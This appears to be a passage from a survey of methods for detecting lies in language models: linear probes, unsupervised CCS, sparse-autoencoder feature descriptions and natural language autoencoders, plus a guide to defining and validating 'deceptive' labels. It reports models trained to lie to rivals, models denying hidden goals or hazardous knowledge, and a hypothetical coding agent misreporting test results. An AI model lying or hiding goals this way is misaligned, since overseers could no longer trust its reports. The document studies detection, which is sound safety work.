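If researchers use only ally trials to fit one probe to the true bit and another to the prescribed answer, the two probes will be the same because their labels are identical. Likewise, annotators who mean D1 (the statement is false) and annotators who mean D2 (the system represents it as false) label plain truths and plain lies the same way, so their labels produce the same probe.

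On rival trials, the two labels are always opposed. Take any pair of rival trials with different bits. If the probe gives the higher score to the trial with bit 1, it ranks the pair correctly as a truth probe and wrongly as a probe for the prescribed answer. If it gives the higher score to the other trial, the reverse holds. Each pair therefore counts toward exactly one of the two AUROCs (a tie counts half toward each), so

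$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Across three training runs, a probe fitted to ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. A probe fitted to ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide what it knew. The prescribed answer on rival trials was the opposite of the truth, so the first probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994.

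The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is not entirely fair, because the better probe learned from about 700 examples and the other from about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers, so some of the gain could come from the extra data. The prompt also states the bit, so the better probe may just read a copy of it that the model retains.

In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial found nothing up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 at deeper layers, so it can't have been reading a simple copy. However, no model lied reliably in that version.

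Aliasing leaves open how the probe will behave on new cases. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes fitted to ally trials still ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also fitted probes to a single Llama model under different system prompts. Two of these probes were perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

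Researchers can fix this by including separating cases in the data used to fit the probe. In this game, these are trials in which the model lies and the researchers know the truth. A developer may have no such examples from a model that nobody has caught lying.

Probes can also score very low when tested on a different kind of lie from the one they were fitted to. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested probes on a model that falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A logistic probe fitted to other lies had an AUROC of 0.14. A probe fitted to half of that dataset, using activations from after a follow-up question, reached 0.94 on the other half.

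### Probes fitted without labels

One way to try to avoid the problems that labels cause is to find a probe without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method for this called *Contrast-Consistent Search* (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a probe that gives the two texts sensible probabilities of being true, without using the correct answers.

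Let $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ be the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" versions of question $i$. The method minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for every question. The probe's final answer to a question is the average of $p_i^+$ and $1 - p_i^-$, and it counts as "Yes" if it is above 0.5. Before fitting the probe, the researchers adjust the activations to remove the obvious difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".

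Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one option. When the researchers first showed one model several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80%.

Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because truth is consistent in a way that few other features are. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that *any* yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in this way. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the others, and choose a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Then, for every question:

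$$\begin{aligned}
\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 &= \left[h - h\right]^2 = 0\\
\min(p^+, p^-)^2 &= \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0\\
\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right] &= \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h + h\right] = h
\end{aligned}$$

This probe has the lowest possible loss, zero, and its outputs are just $h$. The property could be whether the question has an even number of letters.

The proof shows that the loss doesn't favor truth, but a real run may not find the even-letters probe, since a linear probe may be unable to express it. The outcome depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that, after the adjustment for "Yes" and "No", CCS assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is knowledge.

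Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS can detect a different feature from the intended one. They took movie reviews that CCS could normally classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each at random. CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and in many runs it separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic test, they inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's.

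This resembles the permutation argument, in which many readings of a language make exactly the same sentences true. In both cases, a formal condition that seemed to single out one interpretation accepts many. But the "Banana" probe misclassifies about half of the reviews, while a permuted reading never changes a label. A few reviews with known answers would therefore expose the underdetermination in the probe's case.

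Adding more conditions would help only partly. We could also require that "A and B" gets a high probability only if A and B both do. That might exclude "Banana", but the beliefs of any consistent character would pass, and representing what many different people believe is useful to a language model. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods of this kind to have the same difficulty. They also accept that labels don't easily solve the problem, because someone has to know what the model knows, including when it knows more than people do.

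### Which kind of deception lie probes follow

The study of role play by von Klinski and colleagues can be used to test whether existing probes follow D1, D2 or D3 (the system makes the statement in order to produce a false belief). They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the default assistant answered correctly, so a false answer is D1 and, by the assistant's beliefs, D2, but it isn't D3 because the model is only playing a part. A probe for D1, or for D2 in this sense, should have an AUROC near 1, and a pure D3 probe should be near 0.5. A probe that follows the character's beliefs should be near 0.

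At first, the false answers followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and the true answers followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers then put the true answers after the character prompts too. They also ran a compliance test, in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. For example, when the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers are (13) and [11]. The table shows AUROCs for four of the existing probes and a new one, on Llama 3.3 70B.

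| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
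| New probe: statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

None of the existing probes cleanly follows D1, D2 or D3. The probes in the first two rows look like D1 or D2 except on the compliance test, where both classify the correct answer as the false one because it breaks an instruction.

The "Did you lie?" probe comes from Cooney and colleagues, who told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They fitted the probe to the model's activations as it answered the follow-up question. Compliance explains the probe's score of 0.328 better than the character's beliefs do, at least on Llama. When the prompt gave a character a private false belief without any instruction to express it, the probe's output matched the truth almost every time (0.993). On Gemma 4 31B, the same probe passed this test and the compliance test almost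 perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so it must also detect something else.

Other studies have found similar errors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a standard deception probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction. The probe may also have flagged true statements when the model was playing a company spokesperson whose job called for a lie. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* says that its own widely used probe may partly detect text *about* deception.

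The new probe does much better because its fitting data includes questions where the model is instructed, in the system prompt, to answer wrongly, so the true answer differs from the compliant one. The probe follows either D1 or D2, but we can't tell which, because neither the fitting data nor the test set was designed to include honest mistakes. The researchers fitted the probe on simple facts that the model almost certainly knows and tested it only on questions that the default assistant gets right.

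To find out about D3, we need statements that mislead without being false. For *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer. For example, a model asked what industry the chip company Broadcom operates in could mislead by replying that the company "originally manufactured LEDs". Berger fitted probes to true and false statements, presented either on their own or as answers in a short dialogue.

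| Model | Fitted to | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 83% | 19% |

Berger concludes that truth probes miss many misleading answers, and that fitting them to dialogues helps. Both conclusions fit the data, but the probes may not be detecting deception when they flag a misleading answer. In the "Statements" rows, the probes were given each answer without the question that made it misleading, yet they flagged about half of these answers. In the dialogues, the probes may react to answers that are irrelevant to the question. For example, one of Berger's misleading answers to a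 question about what hippos eat is about the prey of African predators. Testing the probes on answers that are irrelevant but not misleading would help show whether they detect deception or irrelevance.

Al Zami and colleagues went further by holding the words fixed. They used the same kind of lie as Moustafa and colleagues, in which a model denies knowing something hazardous. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge. A rule that flagged every such denial would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's internals.

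The researchers then compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The researchers tried several directions based on the difference in activations between deceptive and honest characters. At the model's middle layer, none did better than random directions could.

They had more success with a direction based on knowledge. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same scripted denial after each, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. It detects knowledge, so it can identify a lie only when paired with a denial. It might also respond partly to the kind of question, since a simple text classifier could tell the two sets apart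 95% of the time.

### What the model uses

Klein's edits show what a probe's score responds to in the text, but not whether the model uses the information the probe reads. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether its answer changes.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to give deceptive answers of "True" or "False". They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features, and ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

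They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Much of what the probe detects therefore has little effect on the model's answers.

Removing the shared features didn't make the model honest, though. In one test of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. The features seem to push the model toward saying "True" rather than represent whether a statement is true.

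Probes can also miss activations that affect a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects affected the answer, even though probes could read little from those activations. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the same parts, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

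In Jayabahu's game, the probe that read the truth better again had less effect on the model's behavior. The researcher pushed one model's activations at layer 32 along each probe's direction and measured how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. The rate ranged from 37% to 52% along the direction of the probe that read the truth better, and from 16% to 93% along the direction of the probe fitted only to ally trials.

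Interventions also need checks, since pushing activations too far can break the model. Tiwari and colleagues confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers drew no conclusion from an intervention that failed a check they had set in advance.

A probe can label cases correctly even if the model does not use what the probe detects, just as a barometer can predict a storm without causing it. Someone who only wants accurate labels should therefore test the probe on separating cases first. But if the probe detects something the model needs in order to lie, there is more reason to expect it to work on new kinds of lie. Anyone who wants to make a model more honest by changing its activations needs evidence that the model uses what the probe detects.

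### Where probes do well

Probes have a clear advantage when the text alone doesn't determine the label. *Telling FIBS* tested this with two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had learned the goal in training and the other hadn't, so the same denial was a lie from one and honest from the other. No judge that reads only the denial can tell them apart. The probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

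The two models were trained differently, so the probe might have detected some other difference between them, as the detector that learned to recognize models did. This is less likely because the probe was trained mostly on statements that contradicted something earlier in the same transcript, not on these models. In another test, probes also distinguished a model's real hidden goal from goals it didn't have, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

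This probe was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and it read several layers and many tokens at once. The researchers fitted it to about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Cooney and colleagues had found that earlier detectors did badly on models trained to lie. For detectors that used activations or output probabilities, the median *balanced accuracy* (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. The larger, more varied dataset and the more flexible probe may explain the improvement.

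Training on varied examples isn't always enough to make a detector generalize. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models, instead of probes, to recognize lies. These detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie they were trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others, and combining more types in training didn't close the gap.

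Lie probes are also hard to check on the cases that matter most. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. Models with a planted goal partly solve this problem, because researchers know what they trained the model to pursue. When a model without such training deceives someone, researchers have no known goal to check the probe against.

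## Whether the written description of an internal feature is accurate

Researchers who fit a probe start with a label and look for activations that predict it. They can also work in the opposite order, using an algorithm to split a model's activations into thousands of *features* and then finding out what each one responds to. A language model usually summarizes what a feature responds to in a short *feature description*, such as "political leaders". An auditor who picks a feature described as "deception" relies on that description much as readers of a benchmark rely on its name.

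### Finding a feature and naming it

The usual algorithm is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds a model's list of activations, $x$, from a set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_md_m$$

The number $f_j$, which is never negative, is the activity of feature $j$. Training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m)$$

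The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so that only a few features are active at once. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B turns each list of 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the formula does not reward features that people can understand. Someone therefore has to work out afterward what each feature responds to.

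Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, automates both writing and scoring the descriptions. It collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a language model describes what they have in common. To score the description, another language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a narrow sample, so several descriptions may fit all of them. Neuronpedia described one feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested new sentences in *SAGE* and found that the feature responded to "can't" but not to "won't" or "don't". In an example from *SAEExplainer* (2026), a feature described as third-person singular verbs responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) raises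 a similar doubt about features that are most active on step-by-step reasoning. They may respond to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "therefore", instead of the reasoning itself.

A description can also fit too many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, shows that many distinct features share the same description.

### A feature with arbitrary exceptions

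Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short". A different feature, which responds to "short" and its variants, is active instead. They call this *feature absorption*.

The model still uses the fact that "short" starts with S. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter weakened. Once they removed the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

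Absorption happens because training penalizes activity. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and have length 1, and the model's activation for "short" is their sum. Two separate features would each need an activity of 1, for a total of 2. One feature that points halfway between the two directions needs an activity of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and reconstructs the activation just as well. Training therefore favors a "short" feature that also represents the first letter, and a "starts with S" feature that is inactive on that word. Combining features in this way reduces total activity whenever one property always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

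A language model will describe the feature as "starts with S" because that is a more natural property than "starts with S and isn't 'short'", even though the second description is the accurate one. The strongest examples won't reveal the mistake, because they include only words on which the feature is active. A "deception" feature could similarly be inactive on some cases of deception, and an auditor who relied on it would miss them.

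### The same sentence in two scripts

People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. A researcher can therefore change how a sentence looks while keeping its language, wording and meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test whether features whose descriptions name a kind of content respond to that content. The test set had 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, each in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets. Each sentence also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison.

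Karne first compared which features in Gemma-3-27B were active on pairs of texts, dividing the number active on both texts by the number active on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.39 across the model's layers for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which share no script, language or wording, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. It was 0.73 for a Serbian sentence written in two scripts. Many features therefore respond at least partly to meaning.

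To test the descriptions, Karne chose features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose Neuronpedia description named some content. If a feature responds to that content, it should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the features were inactive on those versions.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
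|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1% of the Serbian sentences on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. One feature described as "political leaders" was active on three versions of a sentence about a leader called Hu, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version.

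The fourfold difference is probably too large, because Karne selected the features with English and Russian sentences, which gives those languages an advantage. The Serbian miss rate was only about twice the Russian rate. The comparison between Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since Karne used neither Serbian version to select features. The miss rate was up to 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin script, and a difference in meaning can't be the reason. Karne suggests that models see less Cyrillic Serbian in training. That fits the order of the columns, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

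Karne looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that missed a sentence may have been active earlier in it, or another feature may have been active instead. The language model that wrote the descriptions probably didn't cause the misses. Descriptions from a different model gave almost the same Cyrillic-to-Latin ratio (1.36), and in a manual check of some of the features that missed, most descriptions fit the strongest examples. "Political leaders" is a reasonable summary of those examples, but an auditor can't tell from it that the feature works less well in some languages and scripts.

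### High scores without reading the description

A bad description may not get a low score. In a common test called *fuzzing*, a language model reads a description and some passages with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the number of marks often indicated the correct answer. In tests stored on Neuronpedia for a GPT-2 model, passages had an average of 3.6 marks when the feature was inactive and 1.9 when it was active.

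A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 across 500 features, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had to give this rule the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version that didn't need this number scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, though its advantage was unclear on a small set of tests for a Gemma model.

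Another way to test a description is to use it to predict the feature's activity at every token. Neuronpedia had cut its stored passages so that activity peaked on the middle token 91.3% of the time. Always predicting a peak in the middle, regardless of the description, gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activity.

The descriptions still contain information. Chen cut new passages at random points, which removed the clue about position, and had the classifier Jev predict activity. The correlation between its predictions and the real activity was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen didn't show that the language models had used the shortcuts, or that published rankings of features were wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a description if a rule that ignores the description scores higher.

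A high score may provide little information about the model, even when the description deserves it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activity patterns the researchers fixed at random values. The ordinary autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the versions with fixed random values scored 0.87. A description can evidently fit a feature well even if training did little to shape it.

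### Bad features and bad descriptions

A description may fail because of the feature or because of the language model that wrote it. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool to separate these causes and tried it on the 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had descriptions from three language models, with three scores per description. Three experts spent about two hours each judging a sample, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

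| Diagnosis | Share of features, by expert |
|---|---|
| Good description | 45–51% |
| No coherent pattern in the activating passages | 43–46% |
| Description misses a pattern in the wording or context | 5–9% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | Under 1% |

Most of the failures therefore came from the features themselves, so better descriptions can't fix them. The percentages are rough, because each expert gave a final diagnosis to only about 100 features by hand. Measured against a more carefully checked set of labels, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. A feature diagnosed as having "no coherent pattern" may also follow a pattern that nobody recognized.

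Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the experts. A rule based only on the scores put 58% of the features without a pattern in the well-described category. An arbitrary split between features would also have been hard to spot from the scores. One feature was active on words such as "station" and "static", and another only on "state". Each description looked accurate on its own, but an expert who compared the two saw that the first feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state".

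These descriptions also cover only what activates a feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's answer. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports that the two do not match for most features where both are clear.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural language autoencoders* describe a whole activation in a few sentences, without first splitting it into features. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for a close match. If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation, the share of variation they recover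 is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

This reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, and some of the descriptions were useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. But the descriptions also made many false claims about the text the model was reading. Claims were more reliable when they were about the text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across several tokens.

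Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description *identifies* an activation. Suppose a description links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't lower the reconstruction score, and replacing it with a false claim might not either. They compare this to Kripke's point that a description can fix what a word refers to without giving its meaning.

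Researchers can test the explanation by intervening on the feature, as they do with probes. In an earlier study, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced an internal "Texas" feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if the original feature stood for Texas.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some tests of this kind. They changed "rabbit" and related words to "mouse" and its equivalents in a description of Opus 4.6 writing a couplet, then used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. So the objection is strongest against the reconstruction score and against claims that nobody has tested in another way.

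One such claim is that Opus 4.6 privately believes it is being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would follow the same pattern. To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but that the model has good reason to think are real.

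Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments, but *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. It tested descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations on questions with known answers. With nearly every phrasing of the question, Qwen was better at identifying a writer's native language from the descriptions than from the writer's own text, so the descriptions contained information that it couldn't or wouldn't report when asked directly. Performance on all the tests improved early in training but later declined on some of them even as the reconstructions kept improving, as one would expect if the reconstruction score rewards something other than useful explanation.

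Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones near the end of training made claims about the text much more accurate. But none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method clearly helped to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which was their closest test of an explanation. They suggest the activations may not contain that information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) proposes a different training objective, which limited the growth of unsupported details in three families of open models.

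### How far revision helps

Researchers who use feature descriptions can accept much of this criticism and reply that a description is only a hypothesis. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They consider a description weakly supported if it only fits selected activating examples, and better supported if it survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for counterexamples among sentences that resemble the activating ones in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. For the "n't" feature, a sentence with "won't" tests the description much better than a random sentence about gardening.

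The *SAGE* system, which found the "can't" feature, automates this process. It starts with four possible descriptions of a feature and, for each one, writes text that should activate the feature if the description is right. It then measures how strongly the feature activates and accepts, revises or rejects the description. For a feature described as "multithreading synchronization", it confirmed that locks in several programming languages activated the feature and that "He turned the lock on the door" didn't.

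Han, Xu and colleagues compared the revised descriptions with Neuronpedia's on 120 features from three models. Averaged over the layers they tested, the score for using a description to write new text that activates the feature rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The score for predicting the feature's activity on other text rose less, from 0.64 to 0.71.

Revision helped more when descriptions were tested by writing new text from them, partly because narrow descriptions score well on that test. For example, text written from the description "the word 'stop'" would probably activate the "starts with S" feature every time, even though the description leaves out almost everything else the feature responds to. Predicting the feature's activity on other text also tests for such omissions, and revision helped much less on that test.

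Revising a description also depends on which counterexamples someone tries. A system that tests the description "political leaders" only on English sentences could confirm it repeatedly without discovering that the feature often fails to activate on the same content in Cyrillic Serbian.

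## How to define a label and test it before use

The designer of an evaluation label can decide what it will mean, then check that annotators and judge models use it that way before anyone scores a model. This is an advantage over working with internal features, which researchers can describe only after an algorithm has found them.

### From a concept to a score

Political scientists have long had to define and test labels such as "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels. The *background concept* is everything people associate with a word, and the *systematized concept* is the definition one research team adopts. *Indicators* are the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth level is the scores themselves. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*.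 They call the indicators *measurement instruments*, which include annotation guidelines and classifiers.

| Level | For "deceptive" | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Lies, half-truths, bluffs, camouflage | Which of these matter for the decision that depends on the score? |
| Definition | D1, D2 or D3 | Does it settle the hard cases? |
| Instrument | Rubric, annotators, judge prompt | Do the people and models who use it apply the definition? |
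| Scores | Share of reports labeled "deceptive" | Do they vary as the definition implies? |

Researchers also work back up the table, since a strange score may lead them to rewrite the rubric or even the definition.

Wallach and colleagues say that AI researchers often skip the second level. For example, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping define a stereotype only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one.

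Even careful researchers can write a test that doesn't match their definition. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, but they prompt one of their judges to also count a *true* statement as a lie if the model believed it was false. This mismatch would make no difference on trivia questions that the model can answer, because its beliefs about them are correct.

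### Choosing among D1, D2 and D3

D1 requires only that the statement is false, D2 that the system represents it as false, and D3 that the system makes it in order to produce a false belief. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead defines deception as any behavior that induces false beliefs and benefits the system, whatever the system's intentions. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Adcock and Collier recommend defending a definition by the goals of the research, not by arguing that the word's ordinary meaning rules out the alternatives.

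The choice of definition can reverse a result. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models hold conversations in four settings, including asking for charity donations and bargaining over items. When a judge counted false statements, charity had the lowest average score (0.167) and bargaining the highest (0.398). When the researchers estimated how much further from the truth each conversation left the listener, charity had the highest average score (0.512) and bargaining the lowest (0.362). Scores varied a lot within each setting, so the exact order is uncertain.

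Abdulhai and colleagues prefer the second measure because it correlated best with 20 annotators' ratings of 60 dialogues (0.788, compared with 0.609 for false statements). That is a good reason to use it if you want to match the annotators' use of "deceptive". But an honest mistake can mislead a listener as much as a lie, so the measure wouldn't suit someone who wants to tell the two apart.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent reports what it has found. The company chooses D2 and writes, "A report is deceptive if it states something that the agent represented as false at the time." It also lists the rival definitions: D1, D3, and Cooney and colleagues' combination of D1 and D2. The chosen definition doesn't settle whose beliefs count in role play. The agent never plays a character in its reports, so the company limits the label to ordinary reports.

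### Building cases with known answers

The company needs examples of each kind of case on which the rival definitions differ. It can create some of them by controlling both the real test results and the log that the agent sees. If the tests fail but the log shows a pass, an agent that trusts the log and reports a pass has made an honest mistake. If the tests pass but the log shows a failure, an agent that believes the log and still reports a pass has lied, even though its report is true.

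Misleading truths are harder to create because they depend on the agent's purpose. The company can write these transcripts by hand and include private reasoning in which the agent explains its choice of words. It should also write honest reports in which the agent considers misleading the user and decides not to. Otherwise, a labeler could score well just by looking for reasoning that mentions deception.

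Transcripts written by researchers are good enough for testing annotators and judges, because the aim is to see which label they choose once the facts are clear. Testing a probe requires activations from a real model, which may not believe or intend what the researchers think it does. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying. In another test, a prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini's reply included stage directions such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction.

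*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks a model's beliefs by asking a neutral question three times, then asking two more questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, it doesn't count the model as having lied. This excludes cases where the model has no stable belief, but the later prompt may still have changed the belief.

### Finding out which definition each labeler follows

The company's first rubric says, "Mark a report as deceptive if it misleads the user about the agent's work." Two annotators and a judge model each label 20 cases of five kinds. The table shows how many they marked as deceptive. (The numbers are invented.)

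| Kind of case | D1 | D2 | D3 | Annotator A | Annotator B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | No | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Misleading truth | No | No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 17 |
| Lie that happens to be true | No | Yes | Yes | 18 | 1 | 18 |

For each labeler, we can count how many of the 100 labels match each definition.

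| Labeler | D1 | D2 | D3 | D1 and D2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 63 | **95** | 77 | 79 |
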